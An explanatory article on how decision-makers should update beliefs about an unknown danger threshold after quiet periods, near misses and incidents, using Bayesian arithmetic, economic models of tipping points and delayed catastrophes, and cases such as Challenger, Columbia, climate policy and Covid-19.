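# How actors update beliefs about unknown danger thresholds after safety incidents

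## What an unknown danger threshold is, and what counts as evidence about it

Some activities are safe up to a certain level and dangerous beyond it, but the people doing them do not know where that level lies. For a skater on a frozen lake, the ice gets thinner with distance from the shore, and at some fixed distance it will no longer bear the skater's weight. Each metre crossed safely shows that this point is further out, but the only way to find it exactly is to fall through. Staying close to the shore avoids the danger, but the skater learns nothing new and gives up whatever they wanted further out. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) uses a skater on thin ice to explain a general model, which it applies to carbon emissions and to the number of infections that a health system can bear.

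In economics, *How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar 2005) traces the problem to a 1976 essay by Murray Kemp, in which someone must choose how fast to eat a cake without knowing its size, and may find that none remains. *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (Tsur and Zemel 1994) examines how far people can run down a natural resource before a species that depends on it dies out. In statistics, *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk 1966) shows that when the truth is not among the possibilities considered, beliefs close in on a set of answers, which may contain more than one, and need not settle within it. In the sociology of accidents, the starting point is Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan 2006) sums up the book's main idea, the normalization of deviance. NASA accepted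 one anomaly in the shuttle's seals, then more, until flying with damaged seals was routine.

### The threshold, and what it is not

A danger threshold is a fixed but unknown level of an activity above which serious harm becomes possible or much more likely. The level can measure almost anything an actor controls, such as distance from the shore, tonnes of carbon, or water taken from a river. The highest level tried is the furthest anyone has gone so far. In some problems the danger lies below the threshold, so the relevant record is the lowest level reached.

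Tsur and Zemel describe a problem of that sort involving a river. In August 1973 a zoologist found a previously unknown fish, the snail darter, in the Little Tennessee River, which the almost finished Tellico dam was about to turn into a reservoir. The case prompted their model, in which a species dies out if the water falls below a minimum level. People know that minimum only roughly, because they know the ecology of the species only roughly. As long as the species survives, the planner can infer only that the minimum lies below the lowest level so far. In the actual case, Congress opened the way for an exemption, the dam was cleared for completion in 1979, and soon afterwards people found snail darters in other rivers. The species had not depended on that one stretch of water, so even a perfect estimate of the critical level there would not have shown whether the species would survive.

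Many risks have no edge of this kind and simply rise with the level of the activity. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, give a formula that covers both cases. Let $x$ be the level of the activity, $b$ the greatest possible impact and $z$ the level around which the change takes place. The impact at $x$ is then

$$\frac{b\,x^{\alpha}}{z^{\alpha}+x^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how abrupt the change is. Take $b = 3$ and $z = 2$. With $\alpha = 1$, going from $x = 1$ to $x = 3$ raises the impact from 1.0 to 1.8. With $\alpha = 5$ the same move raises it from 0.09 to 2.65, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit the curve turns into a step, with no impact up to $z$ and the full impact beyond. The difference matters a good deal for learning. On the gentle curve an actor meets small harms early and can extrapolate from them. Below a step there is no harm at all,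 and so no hint of how near the step is.

A threshold can also be random rather than fixed and unknown. Li and colleagues point out that no level is absolutely safe when the threshold is random. For example, a fish stock that survived one year at a given size may collapse at the same size in a worse year. If the threshold is fixed and crossing it causes harm immediately, a level that has been safe so far will remain safe. Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity And Ecological Events*, found that the type of uncertainty affects which policy is best.

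Calling the threshold "fixed" is a simplification. After a week of hard frost the ice is thicker and the threshold has changed, so the skater's outing last week is only partly informative about it. Better safeguards have the same effect in industry, where a seal of a new design will fail at a different temperature from the old one. Changes can also make the threshold easier to cross. Li and colleagues cite work by Stecher and Baumgärtner (2022) on ecosystems in which previously safe strategies become unsafe when conditions change. A single threshold therefore applies only to one state of the safeguards and the surroundings. Some safeguards, such as a rope round the skater's waist, make a fall less harmful without changing the threshold.

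The limits people set can differ from the danger threshold. Shortly before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F, based on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how managers overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds later. The engineers were unwilling to vouch for a launch below 53°F, but the temperature at which a seal would actually fail could have been some way below that. Such a limit becomes a declared threshold when an organisation's policy requires more safeguards at that level, as AI companies' policies do for the capabilities of their systems. A declared threshold may be well short of the danger threshold or well past it. When an actor crosses one, we know for certain that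 it has reached the level named in the policy, but we learn about the danger only to the extent that whoever set the level had good grounds for it.

### Four kinds of evidence

An actor trying to place the threshold has four kinds of evidence to go on.

- A quiet record is a run of operation without incidents. It could show that the threshold lies above the highest level tried, provided that harm would have appeared by now.
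- A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster and by chance did not. It could show that the threshold is close, or that the actor has already passed it and been lucky.
- An incident is an observed harmful or unauthorised event. It could show that the actor has passed the threshold, but it could also come from some unrelated fault.
- A catastrophe is the serious harm itself. It could show that the threshold lies below the highest level tried, usually too late for the actor to make use of the knowledge.

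For someone skating on a frozen lake, the evidence about the danger threshold would be an hour without any sound from the ice, a long crack under the skates in ice that still holds, a boot breaking through the crust beside an inlet where the ice is always weak, and a fall through the ice.

Economic models of the problem mostly keep only the first and last of these. The planner in Liski and Salanié's model observes nothing until a catastrophe occurs, when it is too late to act; until then, "no news is good news". In their own illustration, a skater can see the first crack and turn back while the ice still holds, but the planner in the model cannot tell that anything has started. This simplification keeps the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out the evidence that investigators of real accidents argue about most.

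That evidence is hard to sort because the labels depend on judgement. Calling a flight a near miss means claiming that it could well have ended in disaster, and the flight itself does not settle that claim. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, notes that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the boosters, had suffered damage on missions for years before Challenger. Before Columbia broke up in February 2003, insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle on every mission. Because those earlier flights landed safely, someone who looks only at the landings sees little cause for concern, while the damaged seals and foam strikes can be read as a series of near misses. On Columbia's last flight, a large piece of foam broke off 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the left wing, but managers classed the strike as a "turnaround" issue, a matter of repairing tiles after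 landing.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

How far a piece of evidence should move a belief is a question with a standard answer. The probability that an actor gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds, that is, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

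$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a rung of an old ladder is cracked, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a cracked rung creaks under a person's weight eight times in ten, and a sound one twice in ten. If the rung creaks, the likelihood ratio is 8/2, or 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 9 and the probability of a crack is 4/13, or about 31%. The creak roughly triples the probability, but the rung is still more likely to be sound than cracked. If the rung stays silent, that is also evidence, because a crack makes silence less likely. The likelihood ratio is then 2/8, the posterior odds are 1 to 36, and the probability of a crack falls to a little under 3%.

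If sound rungs creaked as often as cracked ones, the ratio would be 1 and a creak would not be evidence of a crack, however alarming it sounded. The same test applies to a record without incidents. If weak ice would break at once, standing on one spot for an hour provides no more evidence than standing there for a minute, because the remaining time would be equally quiet whether the weak ice lay one metre ahead or a hundred. Crossing ten new metres safely does provide evidence, because the ice would have broken if the threshold lay anywhere within them.

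The rule does not include a prior. Someone who bought the same ladder at a flea market and gives even odds on a crack will apply the same ratio of 4 after hearing the same creak and arrive at 80%. The two people now disagree by almost fifty percentage points, though both updated correctly. Disputes after an accident are often of this kind, and the way to make progress is to ask whether the parties disagree about the prior or about how probable the event was under each hypothesis.

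### Revising a belief, revising it correctly, and acting on it

An actor may revise a belief incorrectly, or revise it correctly and still not change what it does. On hearing the creak, the first ladder owner might move from 10% to only 15%, which is too small a revision, or might reason that the rung has held yet again and move in the wrong direction, to 5%. The owner might also revise correctly to 31% and keep climbing, which would be foolish if the aim were to change a light bulb but perhaps right if a child were stuck on the roof.

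Tsur and Zemel consider a planner who knows exactly the critical water level beyond which a species goes extinct. Let $V$ be the value of using the river with no species left to protect, $W$ the value of holding the water at the critical level forever, and $\psi$ the penalty society attaches to the extinction. Once the water is at the critical level, crossing it is better if $V - W > \psi$, and stopping there is better if the penalty is larger. Two planners with the same perfect knowledge may therefore act in opposite ways because they value the species differently. Liski and Salanié reach a similar result for uncertain planners. Someone who grows more convinced that a catastrophe is already under way may sensibly continue and take the gains while they last if retreat would do little to limit the damage, but has reason to retreat sharply if that would limit it a good deal. An actor's conduct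 is therefore a poor guide to its beliefs unless one also knows what it stands to gain and lose.

The Challenger accident shows why it matters whether people misjudged a danger or knowingly ignored it. Vaughan concluded that the accident was a mistake rather than misconduct, because NASA's managers had come to regard the seal damage as an acceptable risk and acted accordingly. She had begun her research with the view that the public took from the presidential commission's report, which was that the managers understood the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three of the most controversial decisions against NASA's own procedures and found that the actions she had thought were violations complied with the rules. If she is right, punishing people for recklessness would have done little to prevent a second accident, because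 the organisation had already misread its evidence.

Some NASA engineers saw the evidence of damage to Columbia as a warning. They asked for high-resolution pictures of the orbiting shuttle from Defense Department satellites to assess the damage, but management refused. The engineers' concern did not change what NASA did, and the refusal also denied managers the one new piece of evidence that could have changed their minds while the crew were still in orbit.

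## How a quiet record and an incident should change the estimate

Updating is simplest when crossing the threshold causes harm immediately and harm never occurs below it, so any level tried without harm is safe. A trial without harm has probability 1 if the threshold lies above the level tried and 0 if it lies below. The trial therefore rules out every threshold below that level and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Economists call this truncation of the prior.

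Let $F(s)$ be the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below $s$, and let $m$ be the highest level tried so far. The probability that a further step of size $d$ crosses the threshold is

$$\frac{F(m+d)-F(m)}{1-F(m)}$$

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. An actor that moves from 0 to 10 has a 10% chance of crossing it. Once the actor has reached 40 without harm, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 100, so the next 10 units carry a risk of 10/60, or about 17%. If the actor reaches 80 without harm, the same step carries a risk of 10/20, or 50%.

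A run of successes makes the next step more dangerous, even though each success raises the expected position of the threshold. That position moves from 50 at the start to 70 when the actor reaches 40, and to 90 when it reaches 80. But the actor advances twice as fast as the estimate, so the expected distance to the threshold falls from 50 to 30 and then to 10.

Taking smaller steps does not change the total risk of crossing the threshold. If the actor goes from 40 to 50 one unit at a time, its chances of getting through each step safely are 59/60, 58/59 and so on, which multiply to 50/60, the same as for a single step of 10. Smaller steps do reduce how far the actor overshoots the threshold, which helps if the damage grows with that distance or if some warning comes before the harm.

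### The shape of the prior

The risk in this example rises because of the prior as much as the record. The hazard rate is the chance that the next small step crosses the threshold, given that no earlier step has. It equals $f(s)/(1-F(s))$, where $f$ is the density of the prior. For the uniform prior this is $1/(100-s)$, which rises from 1% per unit at the start to 5% per unit at level 80.

Other priors give different results. Under an exponential prior with a mean of 50, the probability that the threshold lies beyond $s$ is $e^{-s/50}$, and the hazard rate is 2% per unit at every level. A heavy-tailed prior gives more weight to very distant thresholds. For example, under one with the same mean, the probability that the threshold lies beyond $s$ is $(50/(50+s))^2$, and the hazard rate is $2/(50+s)$, which falls as the actor advances. The table gives the chance that an actor unharmed so far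 will cross the threshold in the next 10 units.

| Prior (each with a mean of 50) | From level 0 | From level 40 | From level 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 100 | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| Exponential | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Heavy-tailed | 31% | 19% | 14% |

Three actors could therefore start with the same average estimate, watch the same successes, update without error, and still disagree about whether success has made the next step more or less risky. The uniform prior has an upper limit, so each success narrows the range of thresholds that remain possible. This prior suits an engineer loading a beam, who knows that steel of a given thickness cannot bear more than a certain weight. A heavy-tailed prior suits someone who does not know whether thresholds of this kind tend to lie near 10 or near 1,000. For that person, reaching 80 unharmed is evidence for the larger scale. Averaging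 exponential priors with different means can produce the heavy-tailed prior in the table.

Economic models usually assume, as Liski and Salanié do, that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, use a uniform prior. Their policymaker believes that the climate will shift irreversibly at some unknown amount of warming since 1900, equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27°C. In 2005 the expected threshold was 2.5°C, which implies that the world had warmed by about 0.73°C. Another half degree from there would cross the threshold with probability 0.5/3.54, or 14%. If the world reached 2.5°C without a shift, the next half degree would carry a risk of 0.5/1.77, or 28%.

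Lemoine and Traeger also point out that a threshold makes no difference if warming never reaches it. In their model, the best policy for a world without tipping points lets warming peak at 3.33°C. The probability that the threshold lies above that level is about 27% in 2005, and it would be about 53% if the world had reached 2.5°C safely. A policymaker at 2.5°C would therefore be right to be both more confident than in 2005 that no threshold lies within reach and more worried about the next half degree.

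A quiet record is strong evidence that the present level is safe, but on its own it doesn't justify moving to the next one. Anyone who uses it to argue for going further is assuming a prior with a falling hazard rate, and should be able to explain why that prior fits the problem.

### When incidents also happen below the threshold

Most real activities produce incidents for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Suppose an incident occurs in 2% of periods when the actor is below the threshold and in 10% of periods when it is above. The actor thinks there is a 20% chance that it is above, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. An incident has a likelihood ratio of 10/2, or 5, so the posterior odds are 5 to 4, and the probability of being above the threshold rises to about 56%.

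This leaves a 44% chance that the incident was a false alarm, meaning that the actor is still below the threshold. Imagine 1,000 actors in the same position, 200 above the threshold and 800 below. In one period, 20 of the 200 and 16 of the 800 have an incident. The 16 suffer some real harm, but they cannot tell from the incident alone which group they are in. Although an incident is five times as likely above the threshold, almost half of the incidents happen below it because most actors are below.

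A quiet period has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. Starting from 20%, one such period lowers the probability only to 18.7%. After an incident, it takes about 19 quiet periods in a row to bring the estimate from 56% back to 20%, since

$$5 \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.98}\right)^{19} \approx 1$$

The actor is right to change its estimate much more after an incident than after a quiet period, though this might look like panic followed by stubbornness. From the actor's starting point, an incident has a 3.6% chance of occurring and would raise the estimate by about 36 percentage points. A quiet period has a 96.4% chance and would lower it by 1.3 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out. They must, because an actor that could predict which way its estimate would move on average should have moved it already.

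How fast a quiet record restores confidence depends on how often incidents occur, as well as on the ratio between the rates above and below the threshold. If incidents were ten times rarer, at 0.2% below the threshold and 1% above it, a single incident would still have a likelihood ratio of 5, but the actor would need about 200 quiet periods to return to 20%. Almost every period would be quiet on either side of the threshold, so each quiet period would be only weak evidence of being below it. If instead half of all periods above the threshold brought an incident and the rate below stayed at 2%, five quiet periods would be enough to offset an incident's effect on the estimate.

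An actor can learn much more by investigating an incident than by waiting. Suppose that nine in ten incidents below the threshold come from some ordinary fault, such as a bad weld, and that these faults are just as common above it. Ordinary faults then cause incidents in 1.8% of periods on both sides. Incidents without such a fault occur in 0.2% of periods below the threshold and 8.2% above. If investigators find a bad weld, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate returns to 20%. If they look properly and find no ordinary fault, the ratio is 41 and the estimate rises to about 91%. The earlier estimate of 56% was the average of these two results, which are equally likely in this example. An actor that treats every incident as a false alarm, or every incident as proof that it has crossed the threshold, loses the chance to tell the two cases apart.

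Noise also means that a quiet record makes a threshold below the level tried less likely without ruling it out. If an actor with the same uniform prior goes straight to level 40 and has 20 quiet periods there, the probability that the threshold lies below 40 falls from 40% to 11%. If the actor then moves to 50, the probability that it will be above the threshold is about 26%, compared with 17% without noise. The quiet periods at 40 are evidence that 50 is safe only because they make a threshold below 40 less likely.

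When the evidence is noisy, a reasonable policy may change direction more than once. Tankov (2025) models a society that must keep within a carbon budget of unknown size and cannot be sure from its measurements whether it has passed a tipping point. The society dislikes both cutting emissions before the tipping point and facing the physical risks after it. The best policy alternates between strong and weak action as the perceived likelihood of having crossed the threshold rises and falls. Tightening after an alarm and relaxing after a long quiet spell may therefore be a sound response to the evidence, although outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from inconsistency.

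### Going on, staying put or retreating

Without noise or delay, there is a simple rule for how far an actor should go. One more unit of the activity is worth taking as long as the gain from it exceeds the hazard rate multiplied by the damage from a catastrophe:

$$\text{gain from one more unit} > \text{hazard rate} \times \text{damage}$$

Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 100, and a catastrophe does damage of 100 at whatever level it occurs. The first unit of the activity is worth 7, and the value of each further unit falls steadily, reaching zero at level 70. At level 40, the next unit is worth 3 and its expected damage is 100/60, or about 1.7, so the actor should go on. At level 50, the value and the expected damage both equal 2, so the actor should stop.

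An actor already at 60, perhaps because it got there before anyone suspected a threshold, should not go further, because the next unit is worth 1 and its expected damage is 2.5. But it should not retreat to 50 either. Giving up the last unit would lose it about 1 without making it any safer, because it has already shown that 60 is safe. Only an actor above 70 should come down, and then only to 70, because activity beyond that level is not worth having even without the danger. An actor already anywhere from 50 to 70 should stay where it is, so two actors with the same prior and the same values can be right to settle at different levels.

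Tsur and Zemel first found this interval in the 1990s. Their *Endangered aquifers* (2002) describes a coastal groundwater basin that the sea will break into if the water falls below some unknown level. Going on here means pumping the water lower. They argue for the interval by contradiction. Suppose the water is inside it. If letting the water rise were best, the manager would face no risk, but without risk the best plan at this level is to pump more and let the water fall. If letting it fall were best, the manager would face the risk, and the best plan would then be to pump less. Neither plan is consistent with itself, so the manager should pump exactly as much as flows in.

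A manager who knew the critical level would do best to stop just short of it, whether the intrusion of seawater would ruin the basin for good or only require an expensive clean-up, because the intrusion would never happen. When the level is unknown, a larger expected loss makes the manager stop further from the danger. If the planned stopping level is in fact safe, the manager will never know that for certain, even if the policy was far too cautious.

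Tsur and Zemel (2012) explain in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources* that the manager learns something about the threshold with every safe step but has no reason to change the original plan. The manager made the plan for the case in which nothing has happened yet, and would no longer be following it in any other case. In the numerical example, an actor at level 0 can work out that it should stop at 50, and it will get the same answer when it reaches 49 unharmed. If it reaches 50 and then decides to go on to 60 because nothing has gone wrong, either the original plan was mistaken or the actor has learned something besides its own survival, for example that a catastrophe would be less damaging than it had thought.

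The rule covers only the next unit, so whether it gives the right answer depends on the assumed prior. Under the heavy-tailed prior, with the same damage of 100 and a constant gain of 2.5 per unit, the first unit carries an expected damage of 4 and is not worth taking on its own. By level 30 the expected damage has fallen to 2.5, and every later unit has an expected gain greater than its expected damage. An actor that applied the rule one step at a time would never take the first unit, although it might do better to accept the early expected losses to reach the later gains. This problem does not arise if the hazard rate never falls as the level rises. If the gain per unit also shrinks, there is a single level at which to stop.

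The interval also disappears if the trigger is random, because staying put then carries risk too. In that case, *Endangered aquifers* finds a single best level, and managers who start from different levels should all end up there. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, distinguishes step hazard, the danger of moving to a higher level of capability, from state hazard, the danger of remaining at a level for another month. An example in the paper has a hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11% within a year. If a hazard of that size persisted for five years, the probability would reach 45%, even if the actor took no further steps. Stopping is safe in the pure threshold problem only because all of the hazard is step hazard.

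### An application to climate policy

Tsur and Zemel's *Accounting for global warming risks* also finds the interval for atmospheric pollution. Lemoine and Traeger quantified the effect of an unknown threshold using DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. They considered two kinds of tipping point. One makes the climate more sensitive, so that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. The other makes oceans, soils and forests absorb 25%, 50% or 75% less carbon dioxide. In each run the policymaker knows what the tipping point would do but not where it lies.

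Without tipping points, the best carbon tax for 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and warming peaks at 3.3°C. Adding a tipping point with the strongest change in climate sensitivity raises the tax to $13.50 and lowers the peak to 2.8°C. Adding one with the strongest weakening of the carbon sinks raises the tax to $14 and lowers the peak to 3.0°C. Most of the tax increase comes from the hazard term in the rule above, which reflects the chance that more emissions will push the climate over the threshold. In the published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), peak warming also falls by up to half a degree.

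These results are sensitive to the prior. When Lemoine and Traeger lowered the upper limit for the threshold from 4.27°C to 3°C, the tax for 2015 rose to as much as $16.50 and warming peaked just above 2.5°C. When they raised it towards 9°C, the best policy came close to the one for a world without tipping points. A higher limit moves the expected threshold further away and spreads the probability more thinly, so each degree of warming adds less risk. They also tried a policymaker with an extreme dislike of relying on uncertain probabilities, but for a tipping point of medium strength this raised the tax for 2015 by only 6%. In this model, the policymaker's distrust of the prior matters less than the prior's upper limit, which Lemoine and Traeger concede is a guess.

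Their work also shows when an actor can stop at the edge of what it knows to be safe. At the highest temperature reached so far, the next unit of emissions risks crossing the threshold, while the last unit does not. In a version of the model where temperature responds to carbon dioxide immediately, this jump in risk makes it best to hold the temperature constant for most of the following century. In the full model, temperature lags and peaks only once the carbon dioxide concentration is already falling. Holding temperature constant would then require large policy changes from one period to the next, which would cost more than they are worth, so the plateau disappears. Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, did find a prolonged period at peak temperature in another climate model with an unknown threshold, with emissions rebounding before and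 during that period.

The case for staying put rests on the assumption that a level is safe if reaching it has caused no harm so far. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the policymaker knows in every period whether the climate has already tipped, even though temperature responds slowly to emissions. Liski and Salanié object that such immediate learning is a poor fit for most real situations. If harm can take years to appear, the actor at level 60 in the example may already have crossed the threshold without knowing it.

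## Updating when harm comes with a delay

An actor that crosses a threshold may set off a process that takes years to do any harm. Liski and Salanié give the example of the Greenland ice sheet. Its melting will speed up dramatically above some unknown temperature, but the ice responds so slowly that the world may have passed that temperature in the 1970s or may still be below it. Biologists speak of an extinction debt when a species has lost too much habitat to survive but has not died out yet.

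When harm comes with a delay, survival no longer rules out every threshold below the highest level tried. Economists had mostly avoided this difficulty by assuming one of two extremes. Models that truncate the prior treat every level survived as safe. In models with a hazard rate that depends only on the current level, the catastrophe is bound to come, and the planner can only postpone or soften it. In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner doesn't know which of these situations it is in.

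### The legacy of the past

The planner in their model raises or lowers the level of an activity over time. The first time the level exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, and lowering the level afterwards does not prevent it. The catastrophe strikes after a random delay, and until then the planner sees no sign of it. The delay is exponentially distributed, so a pending catastrophe has the same probability of striking in the next year however long ago it was triggered. If the delay has rate $\lambda$, the probability that a triggered catastrophe is still hidden after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 a year, the average delay is ten years.

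With $F$ as before, let $m_t$ be the highest level tried by date $t$, and $T(s)$ the date at which the activity first passed level $s$. The probability of surviving until $t$ is then

$$p_t = 1-F(m_t)+\int_{s<m_t} e^{-\lambda (t-T(s))}\,dF(s)$$

The term $1-F(m_t)$ is the probability that the threshold lies above every level tried, in which case survival is certain. The integral covers the thresholds that the actor may already have crossed, and weights each by the probability that its catastrophe would still be hidden. The legacy of the past is the integral's share of the total. It is the probability, given survival so far, that earlier actions have already triggered a catastrophe:

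$$\pi_t = 1-\frac{1-F(m_t)}{p_t}$$

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the delay rate is 0.1 a year, and the actor jumps from 0 to 40. After $t$ quiet years the legacy is

$$\pi_t=\frac{0.4\,e^{-0.1t}}{0.6+0.4\,e^{-0.1t}}$$

The probability that the jump triggered a catastrophe is 40% immediately after the jump, about 29% after 5 quiet years, 20% after 10 and 8% after 20. Without a delay, it would have fallen to zero at once. Each quiet year has a likelihood ratio of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90, because a triggered catastrophe has about a 90% chance of staying hidden for another year. While the actor stays at 40, the probability that a catastrophe strikes within the next year is 3.8% just after the jump and still 0.8% after 20 quiet years.

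The legacy depends on both how high the actor's highest level is and when the actor reached it. The table compares five actors with the same prior who are now at a level of 40 and have been unharmed so far.

| How the actor reached level 40 | Legacy today |
|---|---|
| In one jump today | 40% |
| Steadily over the past 10 years | 30% |
| Steadily over the past 40 years | 14% |
| In one jump 20 years ago | 8% |
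| Steadily over 40 years, ending 20 years ago | 2% |

An actor that moved to higher levels slowly has had a long time to see whether the lower levels cause harm, so only its latest steps are largely untested. An actor that moved up quickly has learned little about any of the levels it passed through. Two organisations at the same level, both without accidents, may therefore be justified in holding very different beliefs about whether they are safe.

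### Pressing on, or cutting back and resuming later

Whether a large legacy should make the planner more or less cautious depends on how much a retreat would reduce the damage. In Liski and Salanié's model, the damage $D(Q)$ depends on the level $Q$ at the moment the catastrophe strikes, so lowering $Q$ before then reduces the damage.

They compare two levels. The stopping level is where a planner that knew it had triggered nothing would stop raising the activity. The bracing level is where a planner would settle if it knew that a catastrophe was on its way. Let $h(Q)$ be the hazard rate of the threshold, $D'(Q)$ the extra damage caused by one more unit of the activity, and $r$ the planner's discount rate. The two levels satisfy

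$$\text{stopping level: gain from one more unit}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}\,h(Q)\,D(Q)$$

$$\text{bracing level: gain from one more unit}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}\,D'(Q)$$

The fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+r)$ discounts future harm. With a delay rate of $\lambda = 0.1$ and a discount rate of $r = 3\%$, it is 0.77.

If retreat does little to reduce the damage, the bracing level lies above the stopping level. Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers a planner that starts from a low level in this situation. It never cuts back, and it stops somewhere between the two levels, at a point where

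$$\text{gain from one more unit}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}\left[(1-\pi)\,h(Q)\,D(Q)+\pi\,D'(Q)\right]$$

A larger legacy $\pi$ puts more weight on the second term, which is smaller here, so the planner stops at a higher level. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. Just after the jump to 40, for example, the next 10 units carry a 10% risk of triggering a catastrophe, compared with 17% if the actor knew that 40 was safe. The risk is lower because there is a 40% chance that the actor has already triggered one.

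If retreat reduces the damage a lot, the bracing level lies below the stopping level. The second theorem states that the long-run level then doesn't depend on the legacy. A planner that has never exceeded the stopping level ends up there, while one that has exceeded it ends up at the highest level it has tried and never goes beyond that. On the way, though, a planner with a large enough legacy should cut back first, wait while the legacy shrinks, and then return. The theorem applies as long as the planner's best long-run level is lower than both the highest possible threshold and the level it would choose if there were no catastrophes.

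Suppose, for example, that the actor at 40 gains 1 a year from each unit it keeps running, that it can shut units down and restart them quickly without loss, and that each unit running when the catastrophe strikes adds 5 to the damage. Even if the actor were certain that a catastrophe was on its way, the chance of it striking within the year would be only about 10%. Shutting down a unit for that year would give up a gain of 1 to prevent about 0.5 of expected damage, so no legacy is large enough to justify a retreat.

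If each running unit instead adds 50 to the damage, shutting it down in the first year saves about 0.1 × 0.4 × 50, or 2, and the actor should shut everything down at once. The saving shrinks as the legacy does, falling to 1 when the legacy reaches 20%, after almost ten quiet years. The actor should then go back to 40. Both decisions follow from the same values and the same prior, and only the legacy has changed, though an outsider might think that the shutdown was an overreaction or that the actor has grown complacent.

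Liski and Salanié apply the theorems to a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. In one simulation, the planner prioritizes economic output, and infections start at 32 on the model's scale. The planner lets them rise to a point between the stopping level of 50 and the bracing level of 110, and this point is higher when the legacy is larger. In another simulation, the planner prioritizes preventing deaths, and infections start at 230. The planner imposes a complete lockdown and then relaxes it gradually. Infections return to 230 whether the initial legacy is 10%, 50% or 90%, but a larger legacy makes the lockdown longer and the recovery slower.

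Fatalism can be much stronger when the activity is total carbon emissions. Liski and Salanié assume that each tonne has the same value and adds the same amount to the damage. If the value of a tonne exceeds the discounted damage it would add to a catastrophe already on its way, a planner whose legacy is above a critical level never stops emitting and is certain to trigger the catastrophe. This result depends on the value of each further tonne staying constant.

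Liski and Salanié also suggest that beliefs about the legacy may explain why Sweden had lenient rules early in the Covid-19 pandemic while Finland and Norway suppressed infections, although the three countries had similar health systems and values. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain, which they read as belief in a large legacy. By late 2022, exposure to the virus was similar in all three countries, and excess deaths over the three years were comparable. However, the explanation combines parts of two theorems that cover different cases. A large legacy leads to leniency in the case where retreat does little. Different paths lead to the same long-run level in the case where retreat helps a lot, but there the country that believed in the larger legacy should have had the stricter lockdown.

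### Decision-makers who inherit the past

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) models a decision-maker whose every action adds to a stock, such as carbon in the atmosphere, that never shrinks. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, the arrival rate of a catastrophe jumps from a low background rate to a higher one, but the decision-maker cannot observe the jump. The catastrophe ends all benefits. Because the background rate is the same on both sides of the tipping point, the size of the jump alone determines how much a year without a catastrophe reveals about whether the stock has passed that point. A decision-maker certain of having passed the tipping point would choose whatever brings the greatest immediate benefit, since its actions could no longer change the danger.

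When harm comes with a delay, a period without harm can be a reason for more caution. The revised *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) gives an example in which the decision-maker has a 90% chance of having passed the tipping point at the outset and a 10% chance that it lies at a stock of 10. The action with the greatest immediate benefit is 2. The decision-maker starts at 1.85, while someone who knew that the tipping point was at 10 would start at only 0.59. Harm follows the tipping point after an average delay of one period, so survival quickly makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead. By period 4.9, the probability that it is already behind has fallen to about 6%, which gives the decision-maker more reason to avoid crossing it. From then until the stock reaches 10, the decision-maker is more cautious than the person who knew the location all along.

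Guillouet and Martimort (2024) use this model to justify the precautionary principle, the idea that people should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a serious and irreversible danger. They imagine a long series of decision-makers who share the same goals, each in office only for a moment. If these decision-makers can see what their predecessors did, they can work out the correct beliefs and follow the best path. Someone who raises the stock faster than planned makes all successors more pessimistic, and they then act more boldly.

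Actors who can see only the current stock assume that every predecessor followed the usual rule, so a faster rise in the stock does not make them more pessimistic. That removes one reason for bold action, and everyone acts more cautiously than would be best. Low actions also make it plausible that the tipping point is still ahead, which justifies caution. According to Guillouet and Martimort, the loss from this excess caution is probably small, though they base that on simulations available only on request.

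Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, defend precaution on almost the opposite grounds. In their model, each new decision-maker takes office with a fixed prior and ignores the evidence from past survival. If that prior overstates the probability that the tipping point has already been passed, newcomers act too boldly because they see little left to save. A temporary cap on early actions then helps. Guillouet and Martimort prove this for a tipping point that, if it is still ahead, is either very near or very far away. If newcomers are too optimistic instead, the same reasoning may justify a minimum level of activity.

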